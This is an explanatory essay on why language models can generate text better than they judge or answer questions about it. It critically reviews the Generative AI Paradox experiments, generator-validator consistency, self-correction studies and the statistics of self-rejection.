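# Language models that generate better than they understand or evaluate

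## What it means to generate better than one understands

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to a request, called a prompt. People who can produce good work of some kind can nearly always recognise it and answer questions about it. Since 2023 several research groups have reported that language models write fluent and often correct text, but judge such text, or answer simple questions about it, less well than one would expect of a person who could write it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea its name and illustrated it with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The researchers asked GPT-4 for a two-paragraph story about three people building a house. In the story, three friends spend years saving money and "sketching designs", and then one of them, an architect, sketches the two-storied country house that they build.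 When the researchers asked how many designs the characters sketched in total, GPT-4 answered that the story mentions only one.

Most readers would count several. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), the preprint of the same work, includes the whole story and further questions about it. It explains that the researchers wrote the questions by hand and concentrated on simple ones that GPT-4 got wrong. Hand-picked examples like this illustrate the failure, but they don't show how often it happens or whether people would make fewer such mistakes. Measuring that requires deciding what counts as generating well, what counts as understanding, and what to compare the model with.

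### How one program both writes and judges

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, say "all", and adds it to the text. It then computes new probabilities for the longer text, and "the" has a probability of 0.77. Repeating this step a few hundred times produces a story. Each token depends on all the text before it, and the procedure never changes a token after adding it.

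A language model judges text the same way it generates text, by predicting the next token. To find out whether a sentence is favourable, one can give the model the text 'The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is:' and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. To have a model judge an essay, one puts the essay into the prompt, adds a question about its quality, and lets the model continue. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model), and the model may judge its own outputs or those of another model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common formats: a score for a single response, for instance from 1 to 10; a choice between two responses; and a score against a reference answer, which helps when the judge may not know the facts. A typical prompt, printed in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*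 (2025), contains instructions to "act as an impartial judge", disregard the order and length of the two responses, explain the judgement, and finish with a letter for the better response or a tie.

The same network writes text and judges it, given different input for each task. Forgetting is also not much of an explanation for a wrong answer about a text, because in their main tests of this kind West and colleagues put the model's own paragraph back into the prompt before asking about it.

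Training affects both activities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model, which only continues text. If someone types a question, it may well continue with another question. Jurafsky and Martin explain that instruction tuning trains the model further on questions and commands, each paired with a suitable response. A reasoning model is further trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. The same base model can become an instruction-tuned model or a reasoning model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) turned theirs into an Instruct version that answers briefly and directly and a Think version that writes its working first.

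The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares how a model without reasoning and a reasoning model answer a riddle. The riddle describes something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then forces an interpretation of each line to fit. The reasoning model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, checks them against the lines, and correctly chooses the coffee bean. Part of the reasoning model's process for generating an answer is therefore evaluation, so a comparison of generation and evaluation is fair only if the model may write out its reasoning in both tests or in neither.

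### Two ways to test understanding

Generation here means producing an output, such as an answer, a story, a program or an image, in response to a prompt. Evaluation means judging whether a given output is correct or how good it is. Raters or an automatic check can score what a model generates, but understanding produces no output to score, so West and colleagues measure it by its effects, with two kinds of test.

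In a selective test, the model must pick the right output from a set of candidates. In one example, Austin had a rough day at work, decided to go to the bar, and had a drink that night, and the model had to say why he did this. Answering in its own words, the model explained that Austin probably wanted to relax and get away from the day's frustrations. When given the options "settle down", "go to the bar" and "order a drink", it chose "go to the bar", which repeats what Austin did instead of giving a reason for it.

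In an interrogative test, the model answers questions about an output, here one it wrote itself, as in the house story. The researchers compare this to an oral examination. Such a test covers more than evaluation as defined above, because answering a question about the number of designs requires finding a fact in the text, not judging the text. A model could do badly on the test and still judge stories reasonably well.

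West and colleagues use "understanding" only for what a model demonstrably does, and below the word means only a score on one of these tests. Neither use implies anything about whether a model has an inner life.

### The hypothesis of West and colleagues

The formal version of the hypothesis, for a task *t*, is short:

g(human, t) = g(m_g, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(m_u, t) > ε

Here g is the generation score and u is the understanding score, m_g is the model that generates, and m_u is the model tested for understanding. The arrow means "implies", and ε is a margin. The formula means that if a person and a model generate equally well on a task, the person's understanding score will exceed the model's by more than ε.

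The formula compares generation scores only with each other, and likewise for understanding scores. This avoids comparing the share of stories that raters accept with the share of multiple-choice questions that a model gets right, which are not obviously measures of the same thing. It also means that the hypothesis is only about how models compare with people, so it could still be true of a model that understands a task better than it generates.

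West and colleagues define the margin loosely, asking only that ε be "reasonably large", so a gap of three points might count for one reader and not for another. They also use separate symbols for the model that generates and the model that understands, whereas the 2023 preprint had a single "model" in both places. The later version allows two because the researchers tested GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 on both generation and understanding in text, but for images they used Midjourney to draw the pictures and other models to answer the questions. The image results therefore compare the state of two technologies and cannot show that any single system makes what it fails to understand.

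### Three claims, and the evidence each would need

Discussions of the paradox often conflate three claims. In a *human-relative reversal*, which West and colleagues formalised, a model understands or evaluates worse than people who generate equally well. In a *within-model reversal*, a model scores lower at evaluating than at generating, on the same items and a comparable scale. The narrowest claim, *self-inconsistency*, is that a model rejects its own output when asked about it.

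A model can show a human-relative reversal without a within-model reversal, or the opposite, so reporting one does not establish the other. Suppose writing and judging are scored on a comparable scale, with a margin of five points. If a model writes at 70 and judges at 80, while people who write at 70 judge at 90, the model shows a human-relative reversal because it judges ten points worse than those people. It shows no within-model reversal because it judges better than it writes. If the model instead judged at 60, and people who write at 70 judged at 55, it would show only a within-model reversal, because it would judge worse than it writes but better than those people.

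To show a human-relative reversal, a study needs people who take both tests on the same items and who match the model on generation. Guessing has little effect on this comparison, since the person and the model face the same options and gain equally from luck. The human scores are hard to get, however. Where the people in a study write worse than the model, West and colleagues assume that people who matched it would understand even better. For the interrogative tests, they assume, without measuring it, that people answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly. Both assumptions are plausible for short, simple texts, but the house story supports a human-relative reversal only if they hold.

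Showing a within-model reversal doesn't require people, except perhaps as graders, but it does require a comparable scale for the two abilities, which the other claim does not. Suppose the model that writes at 70 and judges at 80 got that 80 as a raw percentage on yes-or-no questions, half of which have "yes" as the right answer. Random guessing would score 50. If the model can answer some questions reliably and guesses on the rest, it can reliably answer 60 per cent of them and gets the other 20 points by luck, which puts its judging below its writing. On questions with four options, the same raw 80 would correspond to about 73, which is above 70. The order of the two abilities therefore depends on the format of the test and can't be determined from the raw percentages alone.

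Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, build a correction of this kind into their definitions. They subtract from the verification score what a judge would score by always giving the more common verdict. If one candidate in ten is wrong, a useful judge therefore has to be right more than 90 per cent of the time. They also point out that the choice of wrong candidates matters, because it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than to reject "London".

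Published findings on this second claim are mixed. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (2024) reports lower scores for evaluating answers to trivia questions than for answering the questions. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), however, three models checked the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. A judge that approved every step would score exactly the share the solver had got right, so that share is a natural floor for the second comparison.

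Self-inconsistency is the easiest of the three to look for, because it requires only a model's output and the same model's verdict on it, with no people and no answer key. How it relates to ability is a separate question, which two hypothetical models can illustrate. Each answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and then judges its own answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that it accepts | 63 | 56 |
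| Right answers that it rejects | 7 | 14 |
| Wrong answers that it rejects | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong answers that it accepts | 15 | 22 |
| Own answers that it rejects, in total | 22 | 22 |
| Correct verdicts, in total | 78 | 64 |

The two models contradict themselves equally often, and both get 70 answers right, but A gets 78 verdicts right and B only 64. Davidson and colleagues measure how well a model judges its own output by subtracting its generation score from its verification score, which gives +8 for A and −6 for B. A model that approved everything it wrote would be perfectly consistent and would score zero. A flawless judge would reject the 30 wrong answers, more than either A or B rejects. A high rate of self-rejection may therefore be a sign of a good judge, but checking this requires an answer key. A single contradiction may also be due to chance, because the model draws its tokens at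 random, so a careful study would ask the same question more than once.

### Why the usual expectation runs the other way

Recognising is normally easier than producing, and Davidson and colleagues give three reasons to expect the same of models. With facts, picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it. A verdict of true or false is also a choice among very few tokens, while an answer is a sequence in which each additional token could introduce an error. With computation, many problems have solutions that are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. With taste, people can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it.

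*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model that scores responses by the probabilities it assigns them can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a fixed margin, while its chance of producing a correct response grows by no more than a constant factor. If that chance starts at one in a billion and grows tenfold, it is still only one in a hundred million, so the model can reliably recognize correct solutions but will almost never write one. The paper's example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but finding one can be very hard.

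The theorem allows for a model that judges well but generates badly, and it does not rule out the reverse, which is the case at issue here. But when a question has a single right answer, a simple method should make the reverse impossible, or nearly so. A model that answers 70 per cent of such questions correctly could judge a candidate answer by working out its own answer first and comparing the two. Whenever its own answer was right, its verdict would be right as well, so it should judge at least 70 per cent of candidates correctly. If a model generates better than it judges on trivia or arithmetic, then either it does not use this method or the test prevents it from doing so. The method is of little use for stories or jokes, since a good candidate need not resemble the one the model would have written.

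## The same task as free writing and as multiple choice, compared with people

West and colleagues tested whether models, relative to people, are better at writing answers than at choosing them. They took thirteen published language datasets and posed each task both as free writing and as multiple choice. They ran GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 500 items per dataset between July and September 2023, so the scores describe those two models at that time.

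| Kind of task | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Everyday common sense | CommonSenseQA, SocialIQA, HellaSwag, PIQA, αNLG/αNLI |
| How one statement bears on the truth of another | WaNLI, δ-NLI |
| Continuing a conversation | DREAM, Mutual+, FaithDial |
| Questions about a text | RACE, Topioca |
| Summarising a news article in one sentence | XSUM |

In one FaithDial item, the model gets a background fact and the start of a conversation. The fact is that surfable waves occur mainly in the ocean but also in lakes and rivers. In the conversation, someone afraid of sharks asks about waves outside the ocean. In the writing format, the model has to reply using only what the background supports. In the choosing format, it gets the same material and picks from four replies. One mentions lakes, rivers and standing waves, and the others come from unrelated conversations (one asks who the first person to climb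 it was).

The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to score the written answers, and kept the 130 who did best in a paid qualification round. Three workers judged whether each answer was acceptable, and the majority decided. Pairs of workers agreed on 90 to 97 per cent of judgements, depending on the dataset. The multiple-choice format needed no raters, because every item has one option marked as correct.

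People also received a score for each task. Workers took the multiple-choice tests themselves, again with a majority of three. The human generation score was the share of the datasets' existing reference answers that workers accepted, so nobody wrote new answers for the comparison.

### Ahead in writing, behind in choosing

On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models scored above people at writing and below them at choosing, and on 7 both models did. If chance alone decided whether the model or people scored higher in each format, each model would show this pattern on about a quarter of the datasets. At least one of the two would then show it on roughly 3 to 6 datasets, clearly fewer than the 10 observed.

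The size of the gap in a typical dataset is less clear. West and colleagues set no minimum size for a gap to count, and both the models' answers and the references were rated highly for correctness, which leaves little room for a difference between them. With 500 items and scores around 90 per cent, two scores can differ by almost four points by chance. Some of the ten datasets could therefore give the opposite result if the experiment were repeated, though probably not most of them.

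West and colleagues also plotted performance at writing answers against performance at choosing them, with one point per dataset. They found a steeper line for people than for GPT-4 and concluded that the two abilities are more tightly linked in people. That conclusion seems too strong to me, since thirteen points are usually too few to support it.

Each point is a dataset, so a steep line means that people choose well on the tasks whose reference answers raters like. It doesn't show that a person who writes well also chooses well. GPT-4's line also includes a much harder version of XSUM, on which the model scored 19 per cent, and with only thirteen points, one score that low can tilt the line.

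### Who the people were

Testing the hypothesis requires people who take both tests, and the study had none. The human score for writing comes from whoever wrote the reference answers, while the crowd workers supplied the human score for multiple choice.

On XSUM, this substitution probably works against the hypothesis. BBC journalists wrote the references, and the workers would presumably have written worse summaries, so a model that beats the journalists would beat the workers by more. On eleven of the other datasets, the substitution may favour the hypothesis, because they began as multiple-choice tests or something close to them, and the "human generation" is just the correct option. For the question about Austin's visit to the bar, GPT-4 wrote a full explanation, while the human answer is "Settle down". Someone asked to explain Austin's behaviour in their own words would very likely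 have written more. If the workers had written their own answers and raters had preferred them to GPT-4's, people would have done better in both formats and the dataset would not have shown a reversal.

Voting also favours people in the multiple-choice scores. Each human answer was the majority choice of three workers, whereas GPT-4 answered once, by a random draw from its own token probabilities. If each worker is right on 80 per cent of items and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right on about 90 per cent. If GPT-4 gives the right option a probability of 70 per cent, it picks that option only seven times in ten, even though that is its most probable answer. These workers agreed too often to gain as much from voting as independent workers would, but they gained perhaps a few points, which is enough to matter where the model and the people have similar scores.

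### Why raters preferred GPT-4's text

In a separate comparison, workers saw a model's answer beside the human-written reference and picked the better one, or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. They often preferred the model's answer, for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Workers who chose GPT-4's answer tended to cite its length, more elegant style and information, while those who chose the human answer cited its brevity.

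Workers picked these reasons from a checklist. The form that West and colleagues reproduce in the preprint asks which answer is "more correct" and then lists five possible reasons: longer and more descriptive, shorter and more to the point, more grammatical, better in style, or concise without irrelevant information. None of them concerns accuracy, so the reasons workers chose don't show whether they thought GPT-4 was right more often or only liked a fuller answer. The sample form pairs GPT-4's long explanation of Austin's evening with "Settle down", and workers would almost certainly prefer the longer text in a pairing like that.

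A fairer comparison of writing would have people write responses for the study, at about the same length as the models' responses. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) does this. It collected open-ended responses from 156 people and from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, with the models instructed to be short and concise. Another 156 people then chose between human and model responses. The study did not test whether the writers understood what they wrote.

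Later work also gives reason to doubt that the 2023 preference holds for model prose in general. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), the perceived quality of human responses rose as a conversation went on, while the trend for model responses was significantly less favourable. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) argues that many frontier models use grammatical English constructions that people rarely produce and that are associated with difficulty in comprehension. Neither paper repeats the comparison of single short answers, so GPT-4's answers may well have been better in that comparison.

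### From 100 per cent to 19

The most striking number in the study comes from making the wrong options harder. For XSUM and FaithDial, West and colleagues had to construct the wrong options themselves, three per item, and they made two kinds. An easy negative is the right answer to some other item, so on XSUM it summarises a different article. To make a hard negative, they replaced up to two entities in the article, such as names, with others of the same type from the same article. They then gave the altered article to GPT-4 and used its summary as a wrong option. (The preprint also lists an intermediate kind, made by swapping entities in the reference answer itself, which the published version leaves out.)

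On XSUM, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the wrong options were easy to rule out, and 19 per cent of the time when they were hard to rule out. People's accuracy was consistently high in both cases. GPT-4 did considerably better on FaithDial. West and colleagues attribute the difference to length, since they saw the most mistakes on long and challenging material such as summaries of long documents.

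With one right option and three wrong ones, guessing would score about 25 per cent, so GPT-4's 19 per cent is worse than guessing. If the test used all 500 items, GPT-4 got about 95 right, while guessing would get 125 on average. Guessing would produce a score that low only about once in a thousand such tests. GPT-4 must therefore have responded to some difference between the options that led it away from the reference answer.

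One such difference is that a journalist wrote the right option and GPT-4 wrote the three wrong ones. If GPT-4 recognised the right summary on 19 per cent of items and otherwise always picked a summary in its own style, it would score 19 per cent. The usual correction for guessing would make that score negative, because it assumes that a model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would account for a score below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

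The references themselves are another possible cause. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), trained annotators compared 500 XSUM references with their articles and marked unsupported content in 76.9 per cent of the references. This happens because each reference is the sentence a journalist wrote to introduce the article, and the article need not repeat what the introduction has already told the reader. For instance, one reference mentions the 2016 London mayoral election, although the article never gives the year. Maynez and colleagues presume that such additions are true, but in a selection test they still give a careful reader who looks for the summary that the article best supports a reason to reject the right option.

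Swapping entities makes this worse. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) found unsupported named entities in 35.9 per cent of the same 500 references and unsupported numbers in 18.2 per cent. The entities swapped in to make the hard negatives, however, all occur in the article. A model that checked whether each name in a summary appears in the article would therefore tend to accept the wrong options, and to reject the right one on about a third of the items.

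Some of the options marked wrong may have been correct. An XSUM summary is a single sentence, so changing two entities in a long article may not affect it. GPT-4 would then have produced a correct summary of the original article, which the answer key counts as an error. In the parallel image test, workers checked the candidates that were meant to be wrong, but West and colleagues describe no such check for the texts.

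The human scores limit these objections. People saw the same options and mostly picked the reference, so something in the items distinguished it. They may have checked facts or noticed that one summary read differently from the other three. Either way, GPT-4 failed a test that people passed, which is evidence for a reversal relative to humans on XSUM. However, the 19 per cent figure is nearly useless as an estimate of how often GPT-4 misjudged a summary.

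The weak references also affect the comparison on writing. Workers who only had to say whether a summary was acceptable rated the references highly, but by the strict standard of Maynez and colleagues, the human score on XSUM would be around 23 per cent. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) found, across several summarisation tasks, that human-written references contained at least as many unsupported statements as GPT-4's summaries. These references are therefore easier to beat than summaries by a person who is trying to be faithful.

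### Contamination and the choice of models

West and colleagues note that OpenAI's models may have been trained on the datasets, a problem called contamination, but argue that this should affect writing and choosing similarly. They could have gone further, because most of the datasets circulate with their options and answer keys, so memorizing them would help a model choose at least as much as it would help it write. Contamination is therefore more likely to have hidden a reversal than to have created one.

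They also acknowledge that they tested only a few popular models and that more extensive comparisons with people are needed. They guessed that smaller or weaker models would show the paradox more strongly, because GPT-3.5 often showed it more strongly than GPT-4. If they are right, it should have shrunk in the stronger models released since.

### The comparison with people since 2023

No one seems to have published a rerun of the thirteen-dataset comparison with models from 2025 or 2026, so that prediction remains untested. Existing studies cover only parts of it, most often comparing free answers with multiple choice, without a human comparison.

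In these studies, models did better on multiple choice than on free response. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked chatbots about the news in both formats, and in every reported combination of model and region the multiple-choice score was at least as high as the free-response score. The average lead was 11.0 points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 for the weaker GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5's lead reached 32 points on Arabic. Lucky guesses inflate such leads but can't explain all of them. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) asked 18 open models about figures from mythology. The multiple-choice version offered ten figures who play the same role in the myths of different cultures, so a model could not find the answer from the topic alone. The models averaged 0.67 on multiple choice and 0.26 on free response. Correcting for guessing lowers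 the 0.67 only to about 0.63.

The gap is wider still in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), which concerns the Igbo people of Nigeria. GPT-4o mini chose the right option on 87.0 per cent of the questions, but only 2.3 per cent of its free answers were fully correct explanations. The paper concludes that multiple choice rewards pattern matching and that free answers are the real test of understanding. West and colleagues instead treat multiple choice as the test of understanding and free writing as something a model can do without it. Both studies treat the format on which models do badly, by the standard each applies, as the measure of understanding.

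These studies did not compare the models with people, so their results don't contradict a reversal relative to humans. Davidson and colleagues, who found the usual order on factual questions, likewise think the results of West's group concern a different class of task, possibly with different mechanisms.

Most studies that do include people test only comprehension. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) gave people and models the same questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence. GPT-5 answered 93.7 per cent correctly on most of them, but only 46.8 per cent on garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation ("The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb). Apparently, a model that writes fluent English can still misread it. But people also struggle with difficult sentences, and the study did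 not test whether its participants wrote as well as the models.

A 2026 review, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports results closer to the pattern seen with hard negatives. On natural language inference, the kind of task in WaNLI and δ-NLI, models score high compared with people on test items that resemble their training data, but their scores fall quickly on items that don't. This supports the claim that models' judgements are more brittle than people's. The review doesn't cover generation, so it can't show that models' standing relative to people reverses between generation and judgement.

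Grading the free answers in a proper rerun would now be cheaper. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) uses a language model to check whether a free answer matches the reference, and even fairly small models agree with human graders almost as often as two humans agree with each other. This method could replace the crowd ratings for questions with a single right answer. Testing people would still be expensive, because the same people would have to write their own answers and then take the selection test.

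## Questions to a model about its own output

In their interrogative experiments, West and colleagues reused three of the thirteen datasets and reversed each task. For XSUM, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 wrote a news article from a one-sentence summary. For Mutual+, the model wrote the conversation leading up to a given reply, and for HellaSwag, the context before a given sentence. The researchers kept only the texts that crowd workers accepted. The model then received its own text with the options from the earlier multiple-choice test and had to pick the best summary or continuation.

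This arrangement avoids one weakness of the selection test on XSUM, where many reference summaries contained details missing from the BBC article. Here the summary came first and the model wrote the article to fit it, so an accepted article should support the summary. The texts are also new, so no model can have been trained on them. However, the wrong options come from the original items. A reply that made no sense after the original conversation may fit the model's version well, and the answer key would still count it as wrong.

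People who answered the same questions, with the same flawed options, consistently did better than the models, which made frequent errors. These people were reading model-written text, so the gap doesn't depend on the untested assumption that people would score almost perfectly on their own writing. The claim about generation needs other support, however, because nobody in the experiment wrote an article or a dialogue. The researchers assume that the workers could not have produced such text "at the same speed or scale", which is surely true but doesn't address quality. The experiments therefore show that the two models read their own short texts less accurately than people read them. People who write as well as the models would probably also read better, but the experiments didn't test this.

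In an appendix, West and colleagues report the opposite result, that GPT-4 was often better at checking whether its outputs met a writing constraint than at meeting it. They gave GPT-4 thirteen kinds of constraint, such as a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft", seventh "beach" and tenth "math". They collected 50 outputs of each kind and asked it whether each output met its constraint. They suggest that precise constraints are easy to check but hard to meet. Some of the advantage may be luck, because a guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, while a random sentence almost never has "beach" as its seventh word.

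The hand-written questions about stories, such as the one about the house, provide mixed evidence of poor understanding. In another story, three friends find treasure and report it to the town authorities. GPT-4 answered that a reader would expect them to inform the authorities, but also that their decision to do so was the most surprising part of the story. These answers conflict regardless of the answer key. But West and colleagues also count it as an error that GPT-4 said one of the friends, Sara, had discouraged the treasure hunt, because this is not explicit in the story. She is described as constantly discouraging the group's dangerous adventures, and many readers would draw the same conclusion.

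### Generator-validator consistency

In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) ask a model whether each of its outputs is right. In their opening example, from September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15 but answered "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. They call the first prompt the generator query and the second the validator query. In the simplest version of their measure, a model is consistent on an item if the validator confirms the generator's output.

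In that version, a validator that always answers "True" would score 100 per cent. Li and colleagues fix this in two ways. On some tasks, they ask the generator at random for either a right answer or a wrong one. For 89541 − 9374, the model might give 80167 as a right answer or 98815 as a wrong one. It is consistent if it later judges the first "True" or the second "False", so a validator that always answers "True" scores 50 per cent. On other tasks, the validator is given two texts, labelled A and B in random order, and has to pick the one that the generator gave as its answer. Always picking A also scores 50 per cent.

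The scores below are percentages of consistent pairs, measured in June 2023. Alpaca-30B is an openly available model.

| Task | What the model writes | Random element | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | An answer to an addition or subtraction | Right or wrong answer | 67.7 | 75.6 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | A change to one number so that an equation gives a new total | Right or wrong answer | 66.0 | 62.0 | 50.2 |
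| Harmful questions | A harmless reply | Right or wrong answer | – | – | 51.6 |
| Prompt prioritisation | A text that keeps to a persona when the task conflicts with it | Order of options | 79.6 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| Trivia | One correct and one misleading answer | Order of options | 89.6 | 95.3 | 79.9 |
| Style transfer | A rewrite that is, say, more humorous | Order of options | 92.6 | 94.3 | 74.6 |
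| Average | | | 79.1 | 75.8 | 59.9 |

The GPT models have no score for harmful questions because they gave the same stock reply to all of them.

GPT-4's 52 per cent on prompt prioritisation may reflect errors by the generator rather than guessing by the validator, as the paper's sample item suggests. In that item, the generator is asked to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment in the persona of a gun control advocate. The generated text begins by calling the right to bear arms critical, and the validator attributes it to an advocate of the Second Amendment. The validator is right, and the pair is inconsistent only because the generator dropped the persona.

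Li and colleagues also used consistency to train Alpaca-30B. They collected its generator and validator responses, kept only the pairs that agreed, and trained the model to reproduce both halves of each pair. They did this for three rounds without human labels. Average consistency rose from 59.9 per cent (65.1 when the model wrote out its working on the two arithmetic tasks) to 94.1 per cent. Training on all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones, gave 63.4 per cent.

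Agreement can serve as a rough filter for quality. On trivia, consistent answers matched the reference about ten points more often than inconsistent ones. By the third round of training, averaged over the six tasks, generator performance was about ten points higher than at the start and validator accuracy about eight points higher. But in the later rounds, some of the gain in consistency came with a loss of accuracy. Between the first and third rounds, consistency on arithmetic rose from 82.6 to 96.5 per cent while the validator's accuracy fell from 86.9 to 82.9 per cent. On plan arithmetic, consistency rose from 82.4 to 97.0 per cent while the generator's accuracy fell from 63.1 to 47.5 per cent.

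Later work compares whole rankings instead of single verdicts. *RankAlign* (2025) tests whether a model, as a validator, gives higher scores to the answers it is more likely to write, across all candidate answers. Training the validator's ranking to follow the generator's reduced the gap between them by 31.8 per cent on average. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) adds a correction for frequency to the generator's scores.

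### What a rejected answer proves

Suppose a model writes 100 outputs, of which 80 are right, and then judges them all.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right outputs | 72 | 8 |
| 20 wrong outputs | 6 | 14 |

The model rejects 22 of its own outputs, 14 correctly and 8 wrongly. Its verdicts are still right 86 times overall, more often than its outputs are.

Every rejection involves exactly one mistake, since either the output is wrong or the verdict on it is. A self-rejection rate of 22 per cent thus means that the model made at least 22 mistakes per 100 outputs in writing and judging together, but it does not show how many were made in each. The six wrong outputs that the judge accepted are mistakes by both generator and judge, so they do not affect the comparison between the two. The judge is therefore more accurate than the generator if more than half of its rejections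 are of wrong outputs, as 14 of the 22 are here. A researcher who wants to use self-inconsistency as evidence for or against a within-model reversal needs the right answers only for the rejected outputs.

The randomised score of Li and colleagues doesn't separate the two kinds of error either. In their test, the same imaginary model's validator would accept 78 out of 100 answers when the query asks for right ones. If the model always produces a wrong answer when asked for one, and its validator rejects 70 per cent of these, as it did with the accidental mistakes, its consistency is 74 per cent. That is slightly below GPT-4's average, although the model judges better than it writes.

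Before consistency training, Alpaca-30B's validator was right 97.0 per cent of the time on plan arithmetic and its generator 44.1 per cent, with a consistency of 71.2 per cent. Nearly all of the inconsistency must therefore have come from the generator. On style transfer the generator appears to be more accurate, at 89.2 per cent against 75.4 for the validator, but its score depends on GPT-4's grading of the rewrites. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* reports that models sometimes reject their own trivia answers, and interpreting that result also requires separate scores for generation and validation.

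Consistency can also hide mistakes, as with the six wrong outputs that the imaginary judge accepted. A judge that solves the problem again may be especially prone to this, because it will accept a wrong answer if it repeats the mistake. Yet this is the method that should make a reversal nearly impossible on questions with one right answer. *S²R* (2025) compared solving the problem again with checking the given answer from other angles. Solving again was more accurate overall, but it leaned towards calling answers correct, perhaps because the first solution influenced the second attempt.

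### Whether it matters who wrote the text

A model has no memory of writing a text beyond what is in the prompt. If a researcher pastes an article into a fresh query, the model receives it in the same form whether it wrote the article or a journalist did. Authorship could still matter if the prompt marks the text as the model's own earlier turn, or if the text contains a mistake that the same model is likely to repeat when it judges the text.

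*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether a model's ability to correct an error depends on whose turn the error is in. It placed a wrong answer, such as 3 for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, kept everything else identical, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the success rate was on average 64.5 per cent lower when the error was in the model's own turn. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of that difference. The difference was small for reasoning models, and some did better when the error was in their own turn. On one mathematics set, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning traces recovered from 91.6 per cent of errors in its own turn and 88.9 per cent of those in the user's.

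However, when the error was in the model's own turn, this experiment tested whether the model would correct it while continuing the text, without being asked to evaluate it. The effect of "Wait" suggests that many of these models could recognise the error but did not start looking for it. Tsui had planted the errors, so he rightly limits his conclusion to the role in which an error appears and makes no claim about who wrote it. When he took mistakes that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent, so changing the label leaves most real mistakes undetected.

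Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested longer outputs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and reviewed them either in the session where it wrote them or in a new one. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. The scores were 27.1 per cent in the same session and 28.6 per cent in a new one, which is not a significant difference. The evidence is limited because the reviewer in the old session also saw the original request, the records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output, and Song had to exclude one run of uncertain origin. Taken at face value, the result suggests that staying in the same conversation makes little difference once someone explicitly asks for a review.

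Testing whether a model is lenient towards its own work requires comparing its verdicts on its own text with its verdicts on other models' text, and checking how other judges do on the same material. *Hard2Verify* allows this comparison for long solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9 per cent of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1 per cent of those in GPT-5's, and it caught the smallest share of errors in its own. This could reflect leniency, but GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may just be hard to spot. Claude Sonnet 4 called nearly everything correct, no matter which model had written it.

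Some evidence suggests that a solution's resemblance to a model's own reasoning matters more than whether the model wrote it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared models checking their own solutions, solutions from the same model family, and solutions from other families. Models often favoured solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and reasoning training could strengthen this bias. Checking solutions from another family was often more useful.

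How much a model can learn from checking itself also depends on the questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-checks could help considerably on ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions, but were unreliable on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The paper tentatively suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning but fail to detect that a fluent answer is false. If so, self-inconsistency will be least common where a model is confidently wrong, and a low rate of it does not guarantee that the model judges well.

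## Defining a concept correctly and failing to use it

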